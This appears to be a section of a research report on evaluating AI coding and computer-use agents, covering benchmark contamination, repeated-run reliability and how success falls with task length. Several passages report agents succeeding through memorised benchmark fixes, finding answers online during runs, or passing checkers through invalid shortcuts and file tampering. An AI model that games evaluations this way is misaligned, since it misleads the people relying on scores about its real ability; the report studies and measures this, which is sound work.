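### Old tasks and fresh tasks

If a model has memorised solutions, it should do worse on problems that developers fixed after its training. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SWE-bench-Live, which has 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. With the same settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks.

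There is good evidence that the new tasks are simply harder. Their gold patches change an average of 103 lines in 3.3 files, although the median is only 24 lines in two files. The average on SWE-bench Verified is about 14 lines, judging by the figures for each time group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the new tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, and under 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files. SWE-bench-Live also relies on an automatic process, with no human reviewers to remove vague issues and unfair tests. When OpenAI removed such tasks from the original SWE-bench, GPT-4o's score roughly doubled, which is similar to the gap between 19.25% and 43.2%.

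Results within SWE-bench-Live also give little evidence that memory is the main cause. The success rate was fairly stable across issues from different quarters, even though the earlier issues are more likely to have been in the model's training data. The agent did somewhat better on projects that also appear in SWE-bench (23.0% against 18.9%), which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that agents are overfitted to those projects. But only 216 tasks come from those projects, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. Models may still remember SWE-bench tasks better than other old fixes, because many people have copied and discussed those tasks.

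Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. They ran each model five times in the same simple scaffold. These are four of the results:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
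| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The newer DeepSeek version scored 4.5 points higher than the older one on SWE-bench Verified. It gained nothing on the fresh tasks, but led by 2.6 points on another set of tasks from January 2025. Both differences on the fresh tasks are within the range of chance, so they are weak evidence that the newer version had only become more familiar with the benchmark. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic process may let through tasks that nobody could solve from the issue alone, which lowers every model's score.

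By 2026, models were solving most of the fresh tasks too. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, a second-hand summary of the February results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of 57 fresh tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 60.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests. The 13-point gap combines memory, differences in difficulty and chance, and with 57 tasks chance alone could explain much of it. But a model can't have memorised fixes that didn't exist when its training ended. Scores on such tasks rose from about 20% to over 60%, so even allowing for changes in the tasks between months, it is very unlikely that memory explains most of the progress on SWE-bench Verified.

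### The same tasks in disguise

Chen and colleagues avoided unequal difficulty by keeping the tasks and changing how the code looks. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, changed the order of functions within files and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The tests still checked the same behaviour, and a translation program converted the agent's commands and final patch back to the original names.

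| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with the others. For the three models that attempted all 500, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.

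The disguise also made runs longer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 100 actions instead of 46. In one Django task, an agent submitted the same patch in both versions but needed 217 actions instead of 37, because it had to explore the project to find the relevant code. An agent that works on a company's private software may need many more actions than it does on Django.

This is the best available estimate of how much familiarity helps, but it doesn't measure only memorised solutions. Someone who has used Django for years would also work more slowly if all its names changed, and their experience is a legitimate advantage. Some of the drop may also come from the new names making the code harder to read, since "query", unlike "ledger", describes what `QuerySet` does.

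To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. They conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve. But GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Verified, and a quarter of 19 is fewer than five tasks. Chance could easily have hidden a loss that small, and they ran this check on only one small model.

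Familiarity with the projects and tasks seems to have added between a few points and about 11 points to these models' scores. The effect on the leading models of 2026 is unknown. They score over 90%, so even a few points from memory may account for a large share of the differences between them.

### Answers and shortcuts during a run

An agent can also find an answer that was never in its training data. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent with web access may come across a benchmark's instructions, its answers or near-copies of its tasks while it works. A project's version history can also expose the fix if the agent's copy includes changes made after the bug report, so Epoch AI blocks the network and deletes that part of the history. If an evaluator doesn't do this, a pass may only show that the agent was good at finding the answer.

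Cutting off the network isn't always possible, because some OSWorld tasks need live websites and many web tasks involve looking things up. Dong and colleagues recommend allowing connections only to approved addresses for closed test sites, and recording the date of each task and its correct answer for tasks on the open web. They add that answers can also leak in companies, through documents that the agent can search or through records of earlier tests that end up in the training data.

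Sometimes a checker passes an agent that hasn't done the work. WebArena's checker did this before its maintainers required agents to retrieve the data rather than just open the right page. Dong and colleagues note that checks of the final result can also pass a file that looks correct but that the agent produced through an invalid shortcut.

SWE-bench's design prevents some shortcuts, though it can't make up for weak tests. The checker applies only the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project, so other changes the agent made to its computer don't affect the result.

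### Training for OSWorld

OSWorld's tasks are public, and so are the starting files and the reference files that the checkers use. A developer could train a model on them, or write thousands of similar tasks for the same programs and train on those. The similar tasks would make the model better at using LibreOffice and GIMP, but not necessarily other software. The score wouldn't show whether the model had improved only with those programs or with software in general.

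In the summary of its 2025 announcement, XLANG Lab says the success of the leading models "primarily stems from extensive human trajectory data", meaning recordings of people doing tasks on a computer. Training on these recordings isn't cheating, since people also learn to use programs by watching others, and the recordings needn't include any OSWorld tasks. But if XLANG Lab is right, a high score may depend on how closely the recorded work resembles the test, and an agent could do much worse in a specialised program that appears in few recordings.

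XLANG gives no data for the remark, and other results in the same announcement are evidence against it. The best systems at the time were frameworks built around reasoning models such as o3, and XLANG says that some of these models were not trained specifically for computer use. XLANG also expects better general training to improve computer use. The remark probably applies best to models that worked without a framework.

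The announcement also doesn't compare scores on the public tasks with scores on unseen tasks of the same kind. Until someone makes that comparison, we can't tell how much of an OSWorld score comes from preparation for this particular test. XLANG runs submitted agents itself, but that can't show what a model was trained on.

### How well the defences work

OpenAI recommends that benchmark developers password-protect published tasks and put a canary string in their files. This is a unique sequence of characters that lets companies recognise the files and leave them out of their training data. Both measures depend on everyone's cooperation, and neither can do much for SWE-bench, because the original issues and fixes have been on GitHub without a canary string since before the benchmark existed.

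The copyleft licences on SWE-Bench Pro's code may have helped discourage training on it. OpenAI questioned models about the benchmark's tasks in the same way and found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. But the tasks are public, so contamination may be worse in later models.

Private tasks offer stronger protection. OpenAI recommends that benchmark developers write their own tasks and keep them secret, as it did for GDPval, a test of professional work that human reviewers grade. Writing new tasks is expensive, and keeping them secret makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could confirm the fault in the pylint task because its tests were public. With a private benchmark, they have to trust its owner, who may also be selling one of the models. The tasks also don't stay entirely secret if the evaluator has to send them to another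 company's servers to test its model.

Fresh tasks let outsiders inspect the problems afterwards. SWE-rebench adds new tasks every month and flags results on tasks that are older than the model. It had 860 curated tasks by June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). But one month's tasks are too few for precise comparisons, and they stop being fresh as soon as newer models train on them.

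Quality control is also harder at that speed. For the original collection, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to imitate the labels from OpenAI's reviewers. It agreed with them 79% of the time on whether an issue was clear, but always choosing the more common label would have been right about 80% of the time. On whether the tests were fair, it agreed 67% of the time, compared with 56% for that simpler method. The current leaderboard filters tasks for quality and difficulty, and its checks may be better than the early ones.

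Trajectory review, in which people or models read the record of each run, works best against shortcuts, because a complete record will show the agent searching for an answer online or tampering with a file. Memory is much harder to detect. OpenAI could attribute GPT-5.2's success with `edit_only` to memory because the Django version appeared in the model's reasoning. Without that reference, the run would have looked like skilled programming.

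## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

An agent that passes a task without relying on memory or a shortcut may still fail it on the next attempt. In published repeat runs on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, agents passed some attempts and failed others on 12% to 42% of the tasks, depending on the agent and on how many times the researchers repeated each task.

### Counting repeated runs

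Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. With one attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k increases, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work in which somebody can pick out the successful attempt, such as code that comes with tests. An airline's customers can't choose the best of five answers, so the airline needs to know how likely the agent is to get the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this in 2024 with τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customers' requests for refunds and booking changes.

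The steady agent always solves the same tasks, while the erratic agent has the same chance of solving each task. If both have a success rate of 70%, the steady agent's pass@10 and pass^10 are both 70%. The erratic agent's pass@10 is over 99.9%, but its pass^10 is 2.8% (0.7 to the power of 10).

To estimate these measures, the evaluator runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^k for that task is therefore

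C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs, its estimated pass^3 on that task is 35/120, or 29%, and its pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Cubing the measured rate of 0.7 would give 34% for pass^3. That method gives too high a result on average, because a lucky set of runs inflates the cube more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

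If the runs are independent, an agent's ordinary score limits its pass^k, which can't exceed the success rate (the steady agent's result) or fall below the success rate to the power k (the erratic agent's). An agent that scores 80% could have a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%. For a score of 97%, which Claude Opus 5 reached on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests, the range is only 86% to 97%. We therefore learn most from repeated runs when an agent's score is middling.

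### Repeated runs on SWE-bench

An agent can solve nearly the same number of tasks in every run even when the tasks it solves vary considerably. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of the agent of the same name, which its developers tested with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved between 52 and 56 tasks in each run and solved 98 different tasks across the six runs. In each run, it therefore failed at least 42 tasks that it solved in another.

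The best data for SWE-bench Verified come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, for which the researchers ran each agent ten times. These are the results for two open models trained for coding, each in a different scaffold:

| Measure | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run success rate | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Mixed results in five runs (pass@5 − pass^5) | 37.4% | 27.1% |

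After an agent succeeds once at a task, the chance that its next four attempts also succeed is its pass^5 divided by its single-run success rate. This chance is 77% for Devstral-2 and 45% for DeepSWE-preview. An erratic agent with Devstral-2's success rate would have a pass^5 of about 10%, so Devstral-2 is much closer to the steady agent. With DeepSWE-preview's success rate, an erratic agent would have a pass^5 of about 0.5% and a steady agent 34.4%, so DeepSWE-preview is roughly midway between them.

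Devstral-2 was the more consistent of the two agents, but its higher success rate doesn't necessarily explain this, because results vary most when an agent's chance of success is near 50%, and their average success rates are about equally far from 50%. The agents used different models and different scaffolds, so this comparison can't show whether the model or the scaffold made Devstral-2 more consistent.

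Both models also score far below the leaders of 2026. Anthropic averages many of its scores over five trials, enough to calculate pass^5, but readers can't calculate it from the average alone. Repeated runs also make comparisons between agents more precise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which tested these two models, estimates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

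### Repeated runs on OSWorld

Mixed results are at least as common on desktop tasks. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report that Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld's tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Of the 361 tasks, it solved about 130 every time, about 150 on some runs but not others, and about 80 never.

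The 78% is also the highest score the system could reach by making ten attempts and keeping one, even if it recognised every success. Agent S3 achieved a verified score of 69.9% this way, compared with an average of 62.6% for single attempts. If the runs are comparable, choosing among ten attempts achieved about half of the possible gain.

In a separate experiment with three runs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2% of individual runs and on all three runs for 61.2% of tasks (pass^3). After one success, it had an 87% chance of succeeding on both of the next two attempts. That chance was 79% for GPT-5 in Agent S3 and 70% for Kimi K2.5.

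In October 2026, Yang, Qu and colleagues published similar data for six models in *GUI-HARVEST*. The paper mainly presents a method for improving scaffolds automatically, but they first ran each model three times on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks with its original scaffold. They counted a task as flipping if it scored zero in at least one run and more than zero in another.

| Model | Average score | Tasks that flipped |
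|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.6% | 20.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 37.7% | 15.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 30.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.5% | 16.6% |

OpenCUA-32B was the least likely to succeed on one run of a task and fail on another, but it would be a poor choice for work that requires reliability because most of its consistent results were failures. GPT-5 was about as consistent and scored almost twice as high.

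The two studies differ somewhat on GPT-5, although both ran it in Agent S3. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured a single-run success rate of 57.6% and a pass^3 of 45.4%, so 12.2 points came from tasks with mixed results. A mixed task succeeds in at most two of three runs, so at least 18% of tasks were mixed, compared with 12.4% in the other study. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues allowed only 15 steps per run. Another is that a task scoring half a point in one run and a full point in the next doesn't count as flipping.

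An agent's scores on the same task can also vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business software, includes an expense claim graded from 0 to 1. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. The researchers picked this task to illustrate variation, so its results don't show how common such swings are.

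Cost is not much of an obstacle to repeating these tests. Yang and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5 in Agent S3 on all of OSWorld at about $260, so ten runs would cost about $2,600. Newer models may cost more to run, but the companies that develop them could easily afford repeated tests.

### Randomness in the model and on the screen

Runs on SWE-bench Verified varied even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token. One reason is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how a server groups requests. The difference can change one token, which can then change the agent's later actions because they depend on the text so far.

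Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and removed these rounding differences too, with software that computes each request in the same way whatever else the server is doing. They tested three smaller open models, and the results were mixed:

| Model | pass^3, normal settings | pass^3, deterministic | Single-run rate, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 29.3% |
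| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 29.0% |

The last two columns differ because even a deterministic model gives the same output only when it gets the same input, and the desktop changes between runs. Yang and colleagues restored the same saved state twice, a minute apart, and the first screenshots already differed. The clock, notifications, web content and program loading times can all change what the agent sees. In one pair of runs, the agent took the same first four steps but a different fifth, and only one run succeeded.

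Such differences can matter even when they are unrelated to the task. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated tasks after making cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. Earlier agents' performance fell much more when Xie and colleagues moved or covered windows in 2024, though those were larger changes to the desktop.

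Removing randomness can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold at a temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2's score barely changed between its usual setting and zero. A model that always picks its most likely next token may make the same mistake in every run, so its results become more consistent because it fails every time.

### Unclear instructions and changing plans

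An ambiguous request can produce mixed results even if the agent does competent work every time. In OSWorld's text-box task, for example, an agent that moves the boxes in one run and aligns the text inside them in another will fail once and pass once.

To measure this effect, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the checker required, without revealing how to do the task. In a second experiment, they kept the original instructions but allowed up to five retries after a failure. Some agents were told only that they had failed, while others got feedback from a simulated user, a language model that compared their work with the expected result. The table shows pass^3, except in the first row.

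| Setting | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, original instructions | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

With clarified instructions, the number of tasks GPT-5 solved consistently rose by a net 48, and Claude's rose by a net 22. Both models became more successful and more consistent. After one success, GPT-5's chance of succeeding on the next two attempts rose from 79% to 85%, and Claude's from 87% to 92%. Kimi K2.5's chance stayed at about 70%, so clearer instructions helped it solve more tasks but not repeat its successes more often.

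Some of the inconsistency measured on OSWorld therefore comes from checkers that accept only one of the reasonable readings of a task, when a real user might have been happy with another. But real requests are often ambiguous too, and the user may want only one of the readings. The results with feedback suggest that agents would do better if they could ask, but probably exaggerate the benefit, because the simulated user knew from the checker when the agent had failed, whereas a real user would have to notice the mistake.

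Agents can also choose different plans even when the task is clear, and some plans work more often than others. The researchers first had each of the three smaller models write a plan from the instruction and the opening screenshot, then follow it in every run. Combined with deterministic settings, the fixed plan improved OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 little or not at all over deterministic settings alone, and only returned Qwen to about its normal level. A plan written before the agent has tried anything can be bad, and the agent then repeats it in every run.

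Plans based on experience worked better for some models. The researchers compared successful and failed runs of the clarified tasks, used the comparison to write a plan for the next runs, and then revised the plan once. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plan and recovered to 66.2% with the revision. The researchers suspect that the software comparing the runs missed what Claude had done, because Claude often worked through code that changed files without visibly changing the screen.

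Unclear instructions are the best-supported of these causes, since clarifying them improved pass^3 for all three models, though only slightly for Kimi K2.5. The evidence on plans is weaker because comparing earlier runs required knowing which ones had passed. The comparison also gave the agent information about how to do the task, so the gains don't show how much inconsistency came from switching plans. Even with clear instructions and a revised plan, GPT-5 had a single-run success rate of 72.5% and a pass^3 7 points lower.

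### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent that repeats its successes can still be unreliable in other ways. Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in all:

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way under the same conditions? | Run each task five times and compare the results, actions and costs |
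| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes and faults? | Reword instructions, change data formats and make some tool calls fail |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate when it will fail? | Ask for its confidence after each task and compare this with the result |
| Safety | Does it break rules, and how much harm could result? | Have a language model look for violations and grade their severity |

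Their measure of outcome consistency starts with p, the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. The task's score is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With five runs, a single failure lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36, and two failures lower it to 0.04. Five runs also flatter an erratic agent slightly. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because chance alone makes some sets of five runs look consistent. The researchers corrected a mistake in this calculation after an early version of the paper, so older quotations of their consistency figures may be wrong.

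They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because another group had found errors in the rest. They did not test SWE-bench or OSWorld, so their findings apply to those two only by analogy.

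Every model was only modestly consistent in whether it succeeded or failed when it repeated a task, and even the latest models didn't improve reliably on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Costs also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

Most models handled failed tool calls and changed data formats well. Many had more difficulty when the instructions were reworded, particularly on GAIA. An agent that misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different search, whereas τ-bench gives it few wrong actions to choose from.

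Newer models, especially Claude models, were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at telling which tasks they had got wrong. On GAIA, the ability to spot their own errors hardly improved, and it declined in some recent models. An agent might correctly report 80% confidence on average and still give users no idea which fifth of its answers to check. On safety, the newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

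### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose greatly. They base this on an overall score that averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The size of the lag depends heavily on how the researchers built this score. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score and a ninth of the total, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the total by only about 0.03. Taking similar actions in a similar order counts just as much, although many users wouldn't care how the agent got to the right result. Resistance to tool failures and format changes makes up another two-ninths, but most models already score close to the maximum there, so it can hardly rise. The researchers left out safety, which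 improved clearly in recent models, because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures. That is a good reason, but the omission makes overall progress look slower.

Outcome consistency counts failing a task every time as consistent, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with accuracy. Suppose an old agent always solves 10% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its outcome consistency is 1. A new agent always solves 60% of tasks, including all those the old agent solves, solves another 20% half the time, and never solves the remaining 20%. Its outcome consistency is 0.8, but its pass^5 is about 61%, compared with the old agent's 10%, so anyone who needs the work done every time would choose the new agent.

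The researchers found smaller models to be as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. But there are also more tasks that smaller models fail on every run, which raises their consistency scores and may partly explain the finding.

Newer models may also have varied more partly because of their settings. The researchers used a temperature of zero where they could, but models that reason at length before answering don't offer that option, so these ran at their default settings. Most of the reasoning models in the study are recent. Even with these settings, reasoning models were more reliable overall than the others.

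The pass^k results on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are more encouraging. Devstral-2 solved 49.1% of SWE-bench tasks in all five runs, while DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% in an average single run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of OSWorld tasks in all three runs, while GPT-5 in Agent S3 averaged 57.6% in single runs. These comparisons are too few to show a trend over time, but they suggest that agents with higher scores also solve more tasks in every run.

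Part of the claim holds up however one weights the measures. Even with better average scores, users still can't rely on an agent's confidence to find its mistakes, and rewording a request can still turn a success into a failure. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that solved every task would have neither problem, but they point out that agents are still far from perfect on realistic work.

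No single set of weights would suit every use. Rabanser and colleagues note that variety is welcome in a brainstorming tool, and that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for banks and other financial firms that doesn't use an overall score. A firm would have to specify what its agent may do, how independently and under which controls, and set minimum requirements. An agent that fails a safety requirement can't get a reliability profile, however well it does on average. A new model or tool can also invalidate the profile, because the firm would no longer be using the agent it tested.

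## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. In the simplest model of this effect, the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs an error, so one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n steps right is

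p^n

Small differences in p become large over a long run:

| Success per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish about three quarters of 30-step tasks, but only one in twenty 300-step tasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same formula is also a reason for optimism. An agent that completes each step with probability p can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps with success rate s. If p is 99%, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.5% that rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to almost 700. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps the agent can complete, so a half-point gain in p that hardly shows on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one.

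### When the formula fails

The steps of a task tend to succeed or fail together, because some tasks suit the agent better than others. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, for an average of 99%. It would finish about 50% of its 300-step tasks, compared with about 5% if every step in every task had an independent 99% chance of success.

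Steps also differ in difficulty, so how much success falls on a longer task depends on how many hard steps the extra length adds. Most of a run may consist of opening files and scrolling, with one decision that the agent gets wrong half the time. If the other 99 steps of a 100-step task never fail, the average success per step is 99.5%. The agent would still succeed half the time on a 300-step task with the same hard decision and 299 easy steps, but applying the 99.5% average to all 300 steps would predict a success rate of only 22%.

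Agents repair some of their errors. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps ruin the task, and its success rate over 300 steps rises from 5% to 74%. Errors are easiest to repair in work such as programming, where a failed test reveals them. They are much harder to repair when nothing on the screen looks wrong, and some can't be repaired at all, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

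Another drawback of counting steps is that agents take more of them when they are stuck, so a long run can be a result of difficulty as well as a cause of failure. Much of the research therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a person.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon for METR. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success at each length t:

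success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and less if β is smaller. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 20 to 30 minutes.

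A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The people in METR's comparison are new to each task, so a task that takes them two hours may take someone who knows the project much less time.

METR also doesn't treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them at the same time. Its long tasks are jobs such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. This is sensible, but it excludes sets of independent tasks that must all succeed, which p^n describes best. An agent with a 99% chance of solving each of the 1,000 problems would have a 0.004% chance of solving them all.

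A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can also do much better on some of those tasks than on others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success evidently depended in large part on factors other than length.

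### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's data, which is p^n with minutes of human work in place of steps. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which has succeeded so far always has the same chance of failing in the next minute. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

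success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row. In general, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

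Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR had estimated 15. Ord thought his curve fitted the data for six agents about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as a hint that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

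People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, which is far more than a constant hazard would imply.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve in which the hazard can change:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises with task length if κ is greater, and falls if κ is smaller. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord found this persuasive and withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

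The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large one far from it. The table compares the half-life model with a Hamilton curve for κ = 0.6 and a METR curve for β = 0.8, all with the same 50% horizon:

| Task length | Half-life | Hamilton's curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
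| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |

Hamilton's fits don't show which of the last two curves is better, since each was the better fit for seven of the 14 models. But the curves give very different estimates at high reliability. Ord calculated that the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, is 20 times shorter with Hamilton's curve than with METR's. We therefore can't tell from these data how long that horizon is.

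### Does the risk fall during a task?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that Hamilton's curve can arise even if the hazard doesn't decline during any task. Suppose the hazard is constant during every task but higher for some tasks than others. The long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be ones with a low hazard, so success falls more slowly with length than a single half-life would imply. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. The curve therefore can't show that an agent becomes safer as it works, for example by understanding the task or fixing its early errors.

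Repeated runs can help to distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, the share of one-hour tasks that an agent passes in both of two runs (its pass^2) should equal the share of two-hour tasks of the same kind that it passes in one run. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so the share of two-hour tasks passed should be higher than pass^2. If the hazard rises, it should be lower.

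Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison showed a rising hazard, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. The test also relies on assumptions that nobody can check with these data, including that one-hour and two-hour tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases. If tasks that take people twice as long tend to be more than twice as hard for agents, the hazard will seem to rise even if it is constant.

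Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation that an agent's 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when it must succeed in all of four runs instead of just one. If the hazard were constant and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the horizon would be four times shorter.

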